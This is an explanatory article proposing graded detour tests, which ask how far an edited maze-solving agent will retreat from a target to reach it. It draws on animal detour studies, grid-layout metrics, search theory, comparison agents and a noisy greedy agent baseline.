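# Graded detours as a test of edited goals: how far an agent will move away from a target to reach it

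## Background: edited goals, detours and dose-response curves

A graded detour test measures how far an agent will move away from a target in order to reach it. The agents here are computer programs that learned by trial and error to act in a simulated world, such as a maze or a puzzle game. Researchers can change where some of these agents head by altering numbers inside the trained program, without training it again. The altered agent may not pursue the new target as it pursued the old one, around walls and out of dead ends, and a trip across open floor can't show whether it will. In the proposed test, experimenters place the target behind obstacles that require longer and longer retreats, record how often the altered agent arrives, and compare it with agents that learned to reach the same target through ordinary training. Nobody appears to have published that comparison in full, but psychologists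 have tested how animals get around barriers for more than a century.

### Policy networks, activations and edits

An agent of this kind chooses its moves with a policy network, a neural network that takes in what the agent observes (say, a picture of the maze from above) and outputs a probability for each possible move. The network has layers of simple units between its input and output. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one moment to the next. The results, called activations, change with every observation. Even a move of one square to the left changes activations throughout the network.

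Some activations track things a person can recognise. In a network that steers an agent toward a lamp, a group of units might become active only when the lamp is in the upper right of the picture. A researcher who finds such a group can switch it on by hand and see whether the agent heads for the upper right when no lamp is there.

That is an edit, meaning a change to a trained network's activations or weights, made without further training on the task, that alters what the agent does. In retraining, the researcher puts the agent through many more attempts and rewards it for reaching the new target. A learning algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch, without anyone choosing which ones change. If the attempts include awkward layouts, the algorithm keeps adjusting the weights until the agent can handle those too, or until training stalls. An edited agent has had no practice at reaching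 the new target. The researcher has changed only one part of the network, and the other parts, such as those that detect walls or choose a corridor, may or may not use the new target.

### What a forced retreat separates

Suppose an agent has learned to walk to a lamp in a room of 25 by 25 squares. A researcher then edits the agent to target an unmarked square near the far wall. In all ten trials, the agent starts in the middle of the room and walks straight to that square.

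Two different kinds of agent would do this. A route planner works out a path to the square that takes account of the walls. A greedy agent always prefers the move that brings it closer to the target in straight-line or grid distance, regardless of what comes after. In an open room, every move on a shortest path brings the agent closer, so both agents take equally short routes and the ten successes are consistent with either.

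Suppose the starting square is inside a pocket that is closed on the side nearest the target and open at the back. The only way out begins with steps away from the target. The greedy agent walks up to the closed end and stays there, while the planner backs out, goes round and reaches the target. The need to retreat is what distinguishes the two agents. An obstacle alone would not be enough, because a greedy agent can slide along a slanting wall as long as every step brings it a little closer to the target.

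One pocket still gives only a pass or a fail. If the edited agent gets out of a pocket three squares deep, three squares might be its limit, or it might have managed ten. It might also have escaped by luck. Many agents pick their moves at random from the probabilities the network outputs, so even a strongly greedy agent sometimes steps back. If it does so one time in five, three backward steps in a row come up once in 125 tries, and six in a row once in 15,625. Less direct ways to escape by chance also get rarer as the pocket gets deeper. Given a few hundred moves, the agent has a fair chance of leaving a three-square pocket by accident, but almost no chance of leaving a six-square one.

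Testing an agent with pockets of each depth from one to ten squares, while keeping the room and target the same, shows the depth at which its pursuit of the target fails. A layout's detour depth is the amount of retreat it requires, measured in distance or steps.

### Dose and response

Drug researchers face the same problem with a new painkiller. If they give every patient 200 milligrams and three quarters report relief, they have learned little about 50 milligrams or 400. So they give different groups different doses and plot the share of patients who report relief against the dose. Say the shares are 20% on a dummy pill, 25% at 50 milligrams, 50% at 100, 75% at 200 and 80% at 400. This plot, called a dose-response curve, shows where the effect sets in, how steeply it rises and where it levels off. Researchers can compare drugs by the dose that produces half of the possible change, here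 100 milligrams. Without the dummy-pill group, they would credit the drug with the relief that 20% of patients would have reported anyway.

In a graded detour test, the dose is the detour depth and the response is the share of layouts that the agent solves. The success curve normally slopes downward, as survival does in a test of a poison. The half-success depth is the depth at which success has fallen halfway from its highest to its lowest level. The control group consists of trained reference agents, which learned to reach the same target through ordinary training. The test needs them because any agent with that kind of network may fail when the pocket is deep. If the reference agents also fail at ten squares, the edited agent's failure at that depth is not evidence against the edit.

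Animal psychologists used graded series early, though not under that name. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) described putting chicks about four days old on boxes of different heights, in sight of other chicks below. From less than 10 inches, a chick jumped down at once. From 16 inches, it took from five seconds to three or four minutes to jump. From 27½ inches, six of eight chicks jumped within five minutes, and from 39 inches, none would jump. The chicks did not have to make a detour, but testing several heights instead of one placed the breaking point between 27½ and 39 inches.

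### Detour tests on animals

The detour test dates from the same years. In their review, *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*, Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath (2017) trace it to Leonard Hobhouse and Edward Thorndike. Hobhouse let dogs see their owner through a window, and to reach him they had to leave the window and go out by the door. Thorndike put wire or glass between chickens or fish and the place they were trying to reach. Both thought that success showed something beyond innate mechanisms, since an animal governed by those alone would head straight for what it saw. By 2017 there had been at least 127 detour studies, on at least 96 species.

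The psychologist Wolfgang Kohler made the test famous. He worked with chimpanzees on Tenerife from 1913 to 1917 and tried a few simple detours on other animals for comparison. These detours were too easy for the chimpanzees to be informative, but not for the hens. In *The Mentality of Apes*, Kohler (1925) describes hens rushing up and down in front of a wire fence with food on the other side, even when they knew most of the way round. He then shortened the detour while they were still pushing at the wire. One hen after another stopped and ran round the end, though a few kept pushing at the fence even in the simplest layouts. None of them managed a route that began by leading away from the food. This is close to a graded detour test, since the hens gave up at different depths, but Kohler recorded neither the lengths of the detours nor how many hens solved each one.

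Kohler also worried that an animal could reach the food by luck. A hen zigzagging in panic will sometimes arrive at a spot from which the way round is short. He used the shape of the movement to distinguish a real solution, which is one unbroken run from the start to the food, from an accidental one, which is a series of separate dashes that happen to add up to a route. The same check can be applied to software agents, since their every step is recorded.

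Later studies largely agree on what makes a detour harder, and a close target is one of the main factors. Kohler had a dog that would run a wide curve round a fence to reach food thrown well beyond it. When he dropped the food just on the other side of the wire, she stood still, pushing her nose against the fence. Junghans, Sterck and colleagues (2016), in *Defying Food*, measured the effect in long-tailed macaques. Each monkey sat behind a Plexiglas screen with a hole toward either side, and had already practised reaching through the holes six times. The experimenter then placed a raisin behind the middle of the screen, either 10 or 25 centimetres away, and observers scored whether the monkey reached straight at it within two seconds. The sixteen monkeys reached straight ahead in 79% of the trials with the near raisin and 14% with the far one. The practice raisins had all been near, which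 might have trained the habit, so the team tested seven other monkeys after practice at both distances. They reached straight ahead in 95% of near trials and 48% of far ones, a smaller but still large gap. These figures count futile reaches, not successful detours. The far raisin was also difficult or impossible for a monkey to get hold of, so some of the apparent restraint may have been a sound judgement that reaching was pointless.

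Many species, including cats, dogs, chickens and human infants, go round an opaque barrier more readily than a transparent one of the same shape that leaves the target in view. Juszczak and Miller (2016), in *Detour Behavior of Mice Trained with Transparent, Semitransparent and Opaque Barriers*, tested this in a round tank of shallow water. Mice dislike water and will swim to a platform to get out of it. A V-shaped acrylic barrier stood between the start and the platform, which touched the inside of the V. Eleven mice faced a clear barrier, eleven a striped one and twelve an opaque one, and each mouse had twelve trials over two days. On each of the first six trials, mice with the clear barrier spent more time right in front of it, scratching at it or returning to it, than mice with the opaque barrier did. Yet they were not reliably slower than the opaque-barrier group to reach the platform.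 The significant differences in arrival time all involved the striped barrier, which was the easiest. The sight of the platform kept mice at the barrier, but the mice that could not see it lost about as much time in other ways.

The shape of the barrier also affects how hard a detour is for an animal. The amount of retreat is one difficulty among several and not always the largest. In an inward detour, the animal starts outside a V-shaped fence and the target is in the inner corner. In an outward detour, the animal starts inside the V and the target is beyond the point. The inward detour in the mouse tank required no net retreat. The platform was 56 centimetres from the start and each arm of the barrier was only 18 centimetres long, so a mouse that swam straight for the end of an arm was never farther from the platform than when it set off. Only a mouse that had first swum up to the point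 of the V had to back away. In an outward detour, the animal has to back away from the target at first, yet Kabadayi and colleagues report that dogs and goats do better on outward detours. The usual explanation for the dogs is that they avoid confined spaces.

Experience can remove most of the difficulty caused by a clear barrier. Two weeks after the first part of their experiment, Juszczak and Miller gave the mice a refresher on the barriers they had trained with, then switched them all to the clear one. Mice that had learned on the opaque barrier now swam toward the visible platform at first, whereas before they had veered off to the side, so the sight of the platform still drew them. But they took no measurably longer to reach it than mice that had trained on the clear barrier all along.

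Not every species improves in this way over a few trials. Shajid Pyari, Vékony and colleagues (2022), in *Companion Cats Show No Effect of Trial-and-Error Learning Compared to Dogs*, gave 53 cats and 38 small dogs three one-minute trials each at a V-shaped mesh fence. The dogs reached the food faster than the cats, and only the dogs improved from trial to trial. The dogs also kept to whichever side had worked before. Practice can even produce a habit, which is not evidence of planning. After 75 to 80 trips by the long way round, Thorndike's chickens tended to ignore a shortcut when he opened one. The effects of practice are easier to rule out in software agents. If nobody updates the weights between runs and each run starts with a cleared memory, the agent has no more experience at the tenth layout than it had at the first.

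### Self-restraint and route planning

An animal that stays at the fence may not know the way round, or it may know the way but be unable to turn its back on the food. Psychologists call the second problem a failure of inhibitory control, or self-restraint. The usual argument for this explanation is that animals that fail at a transparent barrier often succeed at an opaque one of the same shape, so they must know the route. This argument holds when the opaque barrier is easy, but in the mouse tank it was not, at least at first.

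In one simulation, changing only an agent's restraint changed how long it stayed stuck in front of a barrier. *Direct Approach or Detour* (Tjøstheim, Johansson and Balkenius, 2021) describes a virtual agent with two ways of reaching a red target behind a V-shaped barrier. It could steer straight at the red patch in its camera image or follow a route that a standard path-finding algorithm computed from a complete map. A small network of simulated neurons chose between them. Sensing a barrier close ahead suppressed the direct approach, and the researchers raised the strength of that suppression in steps from 0 to 1, with fifteen runs at each setting. With a single neuron in each group of the network, the median time the agent spent stuck fell from 12.4 seconds at no suppression to 4.5 seconds at full suppression. With ten neurons in each group, it fell from 7.2 to 4.25 seconds. At intermediate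 settings, the times for the smaller groups varied irregularly. The map and the path-finding were flawless at every setting, but someone who saw only the times might have mistaken the slow agents for poor planners.

To test planning more directly, experimenters make the animal lose sight of the target on the way, so that it cannot see the target when it chooses a route. Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* do well on such tests. *Arthropod Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which the spider looked out from the top of a tower at two displays, one of which held lures made from prey spiders. Water surrounded the tower's platform, and *Portia* avoids getting wet. To reach the lures, the spider had to climb down and first walk directly away from them. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* reviews a related experiment, in which fifteen species of spider-eating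 jumping spiders chose between two raised paths. Only one path led to prey, and the prey was out of sight from the ground. Every species chose the correct path more often than expected by chance.

Fish can do something similar. Sovrano, Baratti and Potrich (2018), in *A Detour Task in Four Species of Fishes*, let 149 fish watch a small group of their own species through a window at the end of a corridor. To get nearer, a fish had to turn away, leave by an opening halfway along the corridor and enter one of four compartments, two close to the group and two far from it. On their first choice, 104 fish picked a near compartment, about 70% compared with the 50% expected by chance. Zebrafish did not clearly do better than chance, with 24 out of 41 picking a near compartment.

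The fish may have succeeded without carrying a picture of the hidden group in their heads. Other researchers had already run robots through the same kind of box, in a copy of an earlier experiment with chicks. According to Kabadayi and colleagues, 22 of the 24 robots chose a correct compartment by exploring and reacting to the walls, with no map and no internal record of where the target was. Success therefore does not require a plan, though chicks and fish may still use one.

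Both ambiguities also apply to an edited agent. If it backs out of every pocket up to ten squares deep, it isn't greedy, but a habit of following walls would produce the same result, and the trained reference agents may also succeed that way. If it stays at the closed end, the edit may not have reached whatever part of the network plans routes, or the network may have computed a sound route but a stronger pull toward the target overrode it at each move. The animal results suggest one way to distinguish these two failures. Distance weakened the pull in dogs and macaques, and moving the target farther beyond the closed end doesn't change how far the agent must retreat. An edited agent that begins to escape when the target is moved farther away probably already had a usable route.

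## Measuring detour depth and building the layouts

Kohler could see that some detours defeated more of his hens than others, but he had no unit for measuring the difference. In a grid world, it can be measured in squares. The agent moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and can't enter a wall. Grid distance, or Manhattan distance, is the number of columns plus the number of rows between two squares, ignoring walls. An experimenter with a map can use this distance to calculate exactly how far a route leads away from the target before reaching it.

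### What to measure

The smallest detour needs only one wall square. With the agent at (0,0), the target at (4,0) and the wall at (1,0), the shortest route goes up one square, along four and down one. The distance to the target starts at 4, then goes 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0.

Retreat height is the largest increase over the starting distance that the best route requires, which is 1 here. Time away is the number of steps the agent takes to get closer to the target than when it started, which is 3 here. Away steps are the steps on the shortest route that increase the distance, and this route has one. A tempting choice is a square where the agent can move toward the target, but no shortest route from that square begins with that move. This layout has one, the square above the start, where moving down would bring the agent closer to the target but return it to the start.

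The best route is normally the shortest, but a map may also contain a longer route that doesn't take the agent as far from the target. Retreat height is then ambiguous, and the simplest remedy is to discard the map.

Retreat height and time away can also miss a retreat, because both are measured against the agent's starting distance from the target. Suppose the agent starts 20 squares from the target, walks freely to within 10, and then has to back off to 15 to get round a wall. It has retreated five squares, but the retreat height is 0 because it was never farther away than at the start. The layouts below avoid this problem by starting the agent at the closed end of the obstacle.

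### Path length and away steps

A single move changes either the column or the row by one, so it changes the grid distance by exactly one, up or down. Suppose a route starts at distance D and has *f* steps toward the target and *a* steps away from it. It ends at distance 0, so D − *f* + *a* = 0, and therefore *f* = D + *a*. The total length L is *f* + *a*, which gives

L = D + 2*a*.

Each away step adds two moves to the route, the step itself and a later one that makes up for it. The equation holds for any route on such a grid, not just the shortest. It fails if the agent can move diagonally, and any turns the agent spends standing still have to be added.

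Chip designers have long used this fact to run wires around components. Lafayette College's *Hadlock's Algorithm* describes a method that F. O. Hadlock published in 1977. The method first explores the squares it can reach with the fewest steps away from the target, a count Hadlock called the detour number. Zheng, Lim and Iyengar (1996), in *Finding Obstacle-Avoiding Shortest Paths Using Implicit Connection Graphs*, give the same equation and point out that a route is shortest exactly when its detour number is as small as possible.

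The equation means that adding away steps also makes the route longer if the starting distance stays fixed. An agent that fails at ten away steps may be unable to move away from the target, or it may be bad at long routes.

### The pocket

In the main family of layouts, the agent starts at (0,0) and the target is at (4,0). There is a wall at (1,0), and there are walls along y = 1 and y = −1 from x = −(k − 1) to x = 1. The pocket therefore opens on the side away from the target, and the number k sets how far back the agent has to go to get out. With k = 2 the map looks like this, where A is the agent, T the target and # a wall:

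```
. . . . . . . . .
. . # # # . . . .
. . . A # . . T .
. . # # # . . . .
. . . . . . . . .
```

The agent goes left two squares, to distance 6, and then up two, to distance 8. It then goes right six squares, passing over the top of the pocket, and down two to the target, for a total of 12 moves. The distance peaks at 8, so the retreat height is 4. The agent first gets within 3 squares of the target on its ninth move.

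For any k, the shortest route has k moves left, two up, k + 4 right and two down, so L = 2k + 8. (Going round underneath is just as short.) Only the moves left and up lead away from the target, so there are k + 2 away steps. This matches the equation, since 4 + 2(k + 2) = 2k + 8. All the away steps come first, so the distance climbs to k + 6 and the retreat height is also k + 2. Getting from k + 6 down to 3 takes another k + 3 moves, so the time away is 2k + 5.

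| Layout | Shortest path | Away steps | Retreat height | Time away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| k = 0 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| k = 2 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| k = 4 | 16 | 6 | 6 | 13 |
| k = 8 | 24 | 10 | 10 | 21 |

The k = 0 layout still requires a detour, because its flat wall is three squares wide and the agent has to move two squares sideways to clear it. The open room requires no detour, but unlike the pockets it has no walls. A closer control is to remove the one wall square at (1,0) from each pocket, so that the agent can walk straight to the target past the same side walls.

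All the columns in the table increase together. A success curve from these layouts could therefore show that an edited agent starts to fail at k = 4 and its trained reference agents at k = 8, but not whether height, time or distance walked caused the failures.

### The staircase

To separate height from time, the route has to keep the agent at about the same distance from the target. On a grid, squares at equal distance lie along diagonals. Suppose the target is at (14,0) and the agent starts at (0,0), in a corridor one square wide that repeatedly goes up one square and then right one square. Each move up adds one to the distance and each move right subtracts one, so the distance alternates between 15 and 14. After n pairs of moves, the corridor opens on the right and the agent can walk to the target.

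The retreat height is 1 however long the staircase is. Going from two pairs of moves to twelve raises the time away from 5 to 25, the away steps from two to twelve, and the shortest path from 18 to 38. When the agent is first closer to the target than at the start, it has taken exactly one more step toward the target than away from it. If it has taken all *a* of its away steps by then, the time away must be 2*a* + 1. So for a single retreat from a fixed starting distance, no choice of walls can raise the time away, the away steps or the path length without raising the other two. Only the height can vary by itself, from 1 up to the number of away steps.

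Making the steps of the same staircase bigger can vary the retreat height while everything else stays fixed. If the corridor climbs six rows and advances six columns in total, in steps of one, two, three or six squares, the retreat height is 1, 2, 3 or 6. All four layouts have six away steps, a time away of 13 and a shortest path of 26. If the last leg runs straight right and then straight down, the routes have 12, 6, 4 and 2 turns. But the last leg covers eight columns and six rows, so a walled corridor there can zigzag between right and down enough to give all four routes 12 turns without adding any length.

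An agent may respond to straight-line distance, which does not stay constant along the staircase. At the top of the six-row climb, at (6,6), the agent is still 14 squares from the target on the grid, but the straight-line distance has fallen from 14 to 10. For an agent drawn by straight-line distance, most of the climb would be an approach. If the agent instead starts farther along the diagonal, seven columns and seven rows from the target, and makes six pairs of moves that each take it one column closer and one row farther away, the straight-line distance rises from 9.9 to 13.0. Fully matching the turns then requires a bigger map. Layout designers should compute both distances for each layout. In the pocket, both distances increase during the retreat, but for k = 4 the straight-line height is only 4.2, while the grid height is 6.

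### Tempting choices

Long corridors often aren't difficult. *maze complexity* (2019), a blog post on designing puzzles, makes this point about scoring random mazes by solution length. The longer the solution path, the fewer squares are left for dead ends, and the longest possible path leaves none, so the solver cannot take a wrong turn. An agent that never turned round would get through such a corridor without any information about where the target was.

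A corridor does contain one kind of tempting choice. After any away step on a shortest route, the agent can undo the step, which moves it toward the target but is wrong. Every away step therefore creates a tempting choice, and the pocket has no others, which gives it k + 2 in all. These choices are enough to trap a strictly greedy agent, which would step out and back forever, but they do not hinder an agent that merely tends to keep going, as many trained agents may. Squares where the wrong move leads somewhere new are therefore worth counting separately.

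The pocket can have one of these if the agent starts a little way behind the closed end. With k = 4 and the agent at (−2,0), there are two open squares between it and the end wall. The agent starts at distance 6, and the best route takes 14 moves, four of them away steps. The agent now has a real choice at its first move, because it can walk two squares toward the target before it meets the wall. If it does, it needs six away steps to get out, but the retreat height is still 4 because it is measured from the starting square.

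On the staircase, the designer can open a short dead end toward the target at the foot of each rise. The agent then has to go up even though the square to its right is free and closer to the target. This works for steps of two squares or more. With steps of one square, the dead end would open onto the next step and let the agent avoid the climb.

The same blog post also recommends dead ends long enough not to be obvious, which for an agent that sees the whole map probably means too long for its network to check quickly. Dead-end filling is a standard way to measure their length, and *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) uses it on mazes with a single solution. A program removes every square that has only one open neighbour, apart from the start and the target, and repeats this until only the solution path is left. The length of a dead end is the number of the round in which its mouth disappears.

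Some maze tests instead mislead the agent with false signs. In the mazes of *AMaze* (2024), a sign at each intersection on the path to the goal shows the agent where to turn, and a trap is a sign that points to a dead end. An agent that follows a trap has trusted a bad instruction. In a detour test, only the target's position should tempt the agent, so the map should have no signs.

### Barriers in search theory

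Engineers ran into the pocket problem in the 1980s. A common way to steer a robot was to compute an imaginary pull toward the target and a push away from each obstacle, add them up, and drive in the resulting direction. *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation* (Koren and Borenstein, 1991) lists four faults of this method. The best known is that a robot can get trapped in a dead end, such as a U-shaped obstacle. Such a trap is a local minimum, a place from which every small move looks worse. The paper's remedy is for the steering program to watch for traps and, when it detects one, call a separate route planner that has the whole map. LaValle's *Randomized Potential Fields* describes a simpler remedy, in which the program makes random moves when it gets stuck and then goes back to following the pull and push. If a reasonable number of attempts, such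 as 20, fails, the program starts again from somewhere it visited earlier.

How hard a local minimum is to leave depends on the searcher, so search theorists have measured it in more than one way. The measure that corresponds to time away comes from automated planning, where a program uses a heuristic, a rough estimate of the remaining distance, to search for a sequence of actions. Hoffmann (2005), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, calls a state an exit if one action from it leads to a state with a lower estimate. The exit distance of a state is the number of actions to the nearest exit with the same estimate as that state. In the pocket, with grid distance as the heuristic, the exit distance is 2k + 4, and time away is always one more than exit distance.

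Hoffmann also distinguishes a local minimum from a bench, a level stretch where the program can reach an exit without the estimate getting worse. A four-move grid has no benches because every move changes the distance. The staircase of single squares is the closest the grid can get to a bench.

Hoffmann measured many properties of the search spaces of planning problems, including the size and diameter of local minima, but only the largest exit distances showed an interesting pattern across many kinds of problem. In 12 of the 30 kinds he analysed, a fixed number of actions is enough to escape any local minimum or bench, however large the problem gets. His planner escaped by breadth-first search, which examines everything one action away, then everything two actions away, and so on. For this method, only the distance to the exit and the number of states on the way matter, not the height of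 the barrier.

Retreat height corresponds to a measure from a second line of research. In *When Gravity Fails* (1997), Frank, Cheeseman and Stutz studied programs that solve logic puzzles by changing one variable at a time. They measured how hard it is to escape a local minimum by the smallest worsening needed, which was usually one extra violated condition. Heusner, Keller and Helmert use a similar quantity, the high-water mark, in *Understanding the Search Behaviour of Greedy Best-First Search* (2017). Each route from a state to the goal has a peak, the highest estimate of the remaining distance along that route, and the high-water mark is the lowest of these peaks. The high-water mark minus the starting distance equals the retreat height, provided the shortest route also has the lowest peak.

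The best-known theorem about height concerns simulated annealing, a method that usually moves to better states but sometimes accepts a worse one. The chance of accepting a worse state shrinks exponentially with how much worse it is, divided by a "temperature" that the program gradually lowers. Hajek's *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (1988) proved that when the temperature falls as *c*/log(1 + *t*), where *t* is time, the method converges to the best states exactly when *c* is at least the depth of the deepest local minimum that is not itself a best state. Depth here means the smallest climb needed to reach a lower state. For an agent at the closed end of the pocket, the depth is the retreat height, k + 2. The condition does not depend on the length of the way out, but the theorem is about the very long run, and a detour test has a step limit.

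The two measures can differ widely, as the four staircases show. Suppose an agent is mostly greedy but moves away from the target one time in five, and chooses at random when its open moves are equally good. To get from the start to (6,6), it takes an average of 144 moves with steps of one square, 225 with steps of two, 441 with steps of three, and about 7,300 with a single step of six. All four are equally easy for breadth-first search, since the corridor is the same length in each and the first closer square is always 13 moves from the start. An edited agent whose success falls sharply between the first staircase and the last is therefore probably being pulled toward the target. One that does equally well on all four, and fails only when the corridor gets longer, probably has a limit on how far ahead it can plan a route. The animal experiments left this ambiguity open, and these layouts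 address it without moving the target.

Height and time away leave out two other features of a pocket that affect escape. One is the number of ways out. *Breadth-First Search vs. Restarting Random Walks for Escaping Uninformed Heuristic Regions* (Platnick, Tomasz and colleagues, 2025) compares systematic search with repeated random walks on a branching tree with four choices at each point and the exits six steps away. By its formulas, if one of the 4,096 end points is an exit, breadth-first search examines about 3,400 states on average, while random walks six steps long may need around 24,600. With 16 exits, the random walks need slightly fewer than breadth-first search. A second opening in a pocket could thus help an agent that moves at random much more than one that plans.

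The other is floor area. Hernández and Baier (2014), in *Avoiding and Escaping Depressions in Real-Time Heuristic Search*, examine an agent that starts with grid distance as its estimate and corrects the estimate for each square it visits. In their example, it has to correct the estimates throughout the misleading region before it can leave, visiting squares beside a wall twice and the others three times. The time it needs grows in proportion to the region's area. With the same retreat height, a pocket three squares wide would hold such an agent longer than a pocket one square wide. Agents with memory might behave similarly, so pocket width should stay constant across doses.

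### Generating matched layouts

Existing maze generators control size and path length but seldom control how far a route retreats from the target. In one of the two datasets of *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024), each random maze had to have a solution at least as long as the maze's side. This removes trivial mazes but doesn't guarantee a detour. Opposite corners of a 10 by 10 maze are 18 moves apart, so a route between them can pass the filter without ever moving away from the target. The hardest group in *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) has shortest paths of 28 to 42 steps on a 20 by 20 grid, but these lengths don't show how much of the route was retreat either. The benchmark's use of paired mazes is worth copying, though. It has six pairs, each generated from a single random seed, with traps in only one maze of the pair.

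*A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (2023) describes software that lets the user limit the number of forks and open squares, discard mazes with short solutions, and remove duplicates. A filter for away steps would be a small addition, since their number is half the difference between path length and starting distance.

By that relation, the target must start two squares closer for each extra away step to keep the total path length L the same. In the pocket family, putting the target at (20 − 2k, 0) gives a path of 24 moves for every k, but the target is 20 squares away for k = 0 and only 4 for k = 8. Being nearer may strengthen the target's pull on an agent, as it did for Kohler's dog and the macaques. Building some pockets at several starting distances lets the analysis estimate the effect of nearness separately.

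A full procedure could run as follows.

1. Fix the size of the map, the total path length, the number of turns, the number of wall squares and the number and length of the dead ends. A 31 by 31 map has room for all the layouts above.
2. Choose the away steps and the retreat height for each dose. The starting distance follows as L − 2*a*. For a series in which only height varies, keep the away steps constant and change the size of the stairs.
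3. Write the route as a list of moves, with the retreat first and the approach second. Add zigzags to the approach until the number of turns is right, and wall in both sides of the zigzags so that the agent can't cut the corners.
4. Add the dead ends, all pointing toward the target. Then make up the number of wall squares with blocks placed well away from the route. A pocket with k = 8 has 19 wall squares and one with k = 0 has three, so the second needs 16 more.
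5. Check the map by computer. A breadth-first search outward from the target gives the true number of moves from every square, and with it the path length and the away steps. To find the retreat height, allow only squares within the starting distance of the target, then one square farther, then two, until start and target are connected. The number of squares added is the height. If the shortest route climbs higher than that, discard the map.
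6. Count the tempting choices. On the shortest route, these are the squares with an open neighbour that is closer to the target on the grid but farther from it in true moves. Leave out the square the agent has just come from, and count those cases separately.
7. Make eight versions of each map by rotating and reflecting it, so that an agent with a habit of going up or left gains nothing overall. Pair each version with a copy in which the end wall is open.

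Some of these targets conflict. A straight walk across an open room has no turns, so the zero-dose layout can match the others only if walls force a zigzag, and then the room is no longer open. Where an exact match is impossible, it is better to vary the number of turns within each dose as well as between doses than to let it rise in step with depth, so that the analysis can separate the effect of turns from the effect of depth.

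Hand-built layouts may also be unfamiliar to the agent. One that trained only on mazes full of narrow corridors may fail in a pocket on an open floor because it has never seen an open floor. For such an agent it is safer to draw many thousands of mazes from the generator used in its training, measure each one as in steps 5 and 6, and pick sets that match in length and turns but differ in depth. Few of these mazes will start the agent in a local minimum, so the measurements should include the largest climb from the lowest point reached so far as well as the climb above the starting distance. If deep retreats are too rare, a program can search for them. *Design-Centric Maze Generation* (Kim, Grove and colleagues, 2019) describes such a search for game designers, who specify the properties they want, including the shape of the solution path, and choose among several mazes that have them.

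## Comparison agents, scoring and controls

An edited agent's success rate means little without comparisons. One comparison is with trained reference agents, and five others help explain a high or low score.

### Seven comparisons

| Agent or program | What it heads for | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest-path solver | The test target | Whether the layout has a solution, and how long it is |
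| Trained reference agent | The test target, after ordinary training | How deep a detour this kind of network can manage |
| Unedited agent, original target | The real target object in its usual place | Whether the agent could make such detours before the edit |
| Unedited agent, object moved | The real target object on the test square | Whether the agent can follow what it sees to a new place |
| Edited agent | The test target, because of the edit | How far the edit carries |
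| Same agent, random edit of equal size | Nowhere in particular | How much success comes from merely disturbing the network |
| Greedy agent | The test target | How much success requires no planning |

At six away steps, these might score 100%, 90%, 85%, 70%, 40%, 10% and 5%, from top to bottom. The unedited agent does nearly as well on its own target (85%) as the trained reference agent does on the test target (90%), so it had the skill before the edit. Moving the object lowers the score to 70%, a loss unrelated to the edit. The edited agent scores 40%, which is 30 points more than the random edit achieves and 30 points less than a fully successful edit would, judging by the moved-object score.

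Moving the real object is a useful ceiling because the agent has the same weights in both cases and differs only in whether it gets the new location from its ordinary input or from the edit. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports that moving the real object, a piece of cheese, worked better than any of the edits tried on its maze agent.

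Training the reference agents takes the most compute. They need the same architecture, maze generator and amount of training as the edited agent, and should differ only in where the target was. If their training included deep pockets and the edited agent's did not, any gap between them could reflect practice as well as the edit. The agent that Mini and colleagues edited came from a set of 15 networks, where the cheese for network *n* was always somewhere in the top right *n* by *n* squares of the maze. They mainly edited the fifth. The fifteenth is the closest available substitute for a reference agent trained on targets farther from the corner, though its region still covers only part of a 25 by 25 grid.

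Matching a random edit to a real one is difficult because edits of equal size can have very different effects. "Equal size" normally means that the added vectors have the same length (norm). Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used this control on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. They tried to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The real edits succeeded in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, but random edits of similar size also succeeded in 28% to 34%. The standard deviation across five random edits was at least about as large as the average, so some must have worked far more often than others. A baseline from a single random edit could therefore be much too high or too low.

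Two edits of equal size may also disturb a network by different amounts. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) controlled for this in language models, adding vectors that made behaviours such as flattery or refusal more or less likely. Raj compared each real vector with two kinds of random vector, using 20 of each. The first kind had the same size as the real vector. Raj scaled the second kind until it changed the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. The random vectors had almost no effect on the intended behaviour on average, while the real vectors shifted it by about 12 percentage points. The equivalent for a maze agent is to scale each random edit until it changes move probabilities on maps outside the test as much as the real edit does.

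### The noisy greedy agent

A strictly greedy agent is too weak a comparison, because trained networks often step back by chance. Suppose instead that a greedy agent moves toward the target with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. It starts at the closed end of a corridor one square wide, *d* squares from the mouth. At the closed end, a move toward the target hits the wall and uses up a turn.

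Let *h*ᵢ be the average number of moves it takes to get from *i* squares back to *i* + 1 squares back. At the closed end this is 1/0.2 = 5. Farther back, the agent succeeds at once one time in five. Otherwise it slips one square toward the closed end, has to regain that square, and then tries again. This gives

*h*ᵢ = 1 + 0.8(*h*ᵢ₋₁ + *h*ᵢ), or *h*ᵢ = 5 + 4*h*ᵢ₋₁.

The successive squares therefore take 5, 25, 105 and 425 moves, and adding them up gives 5, 30, 135 and 560 moves to leave pockets of depth 1, 2, 3 and 4. In general the average is (20(4ᵈ − 1) − 15*d*)/9. Each extra square soon multiplies it by about four, the ratio of toward steps to away steps. (The staircase figures earlier assumed that the agent never pushes against a wall. On that assumption the averages here would be 1, 10, 51 and 220, with the same long-run growth.)

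The share of runs in which the agent gets out depends on how many moves the experimenter allows.

| Depth | Average moves to leave | Out within 100 moves | Out within 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 30 | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 135 | 52% | 100% |
| 4 | 560 | 16% | 83% |
| 5 | 2,265 | 4% | 36% |
| 6 | 9,090 | 1% | 10% |

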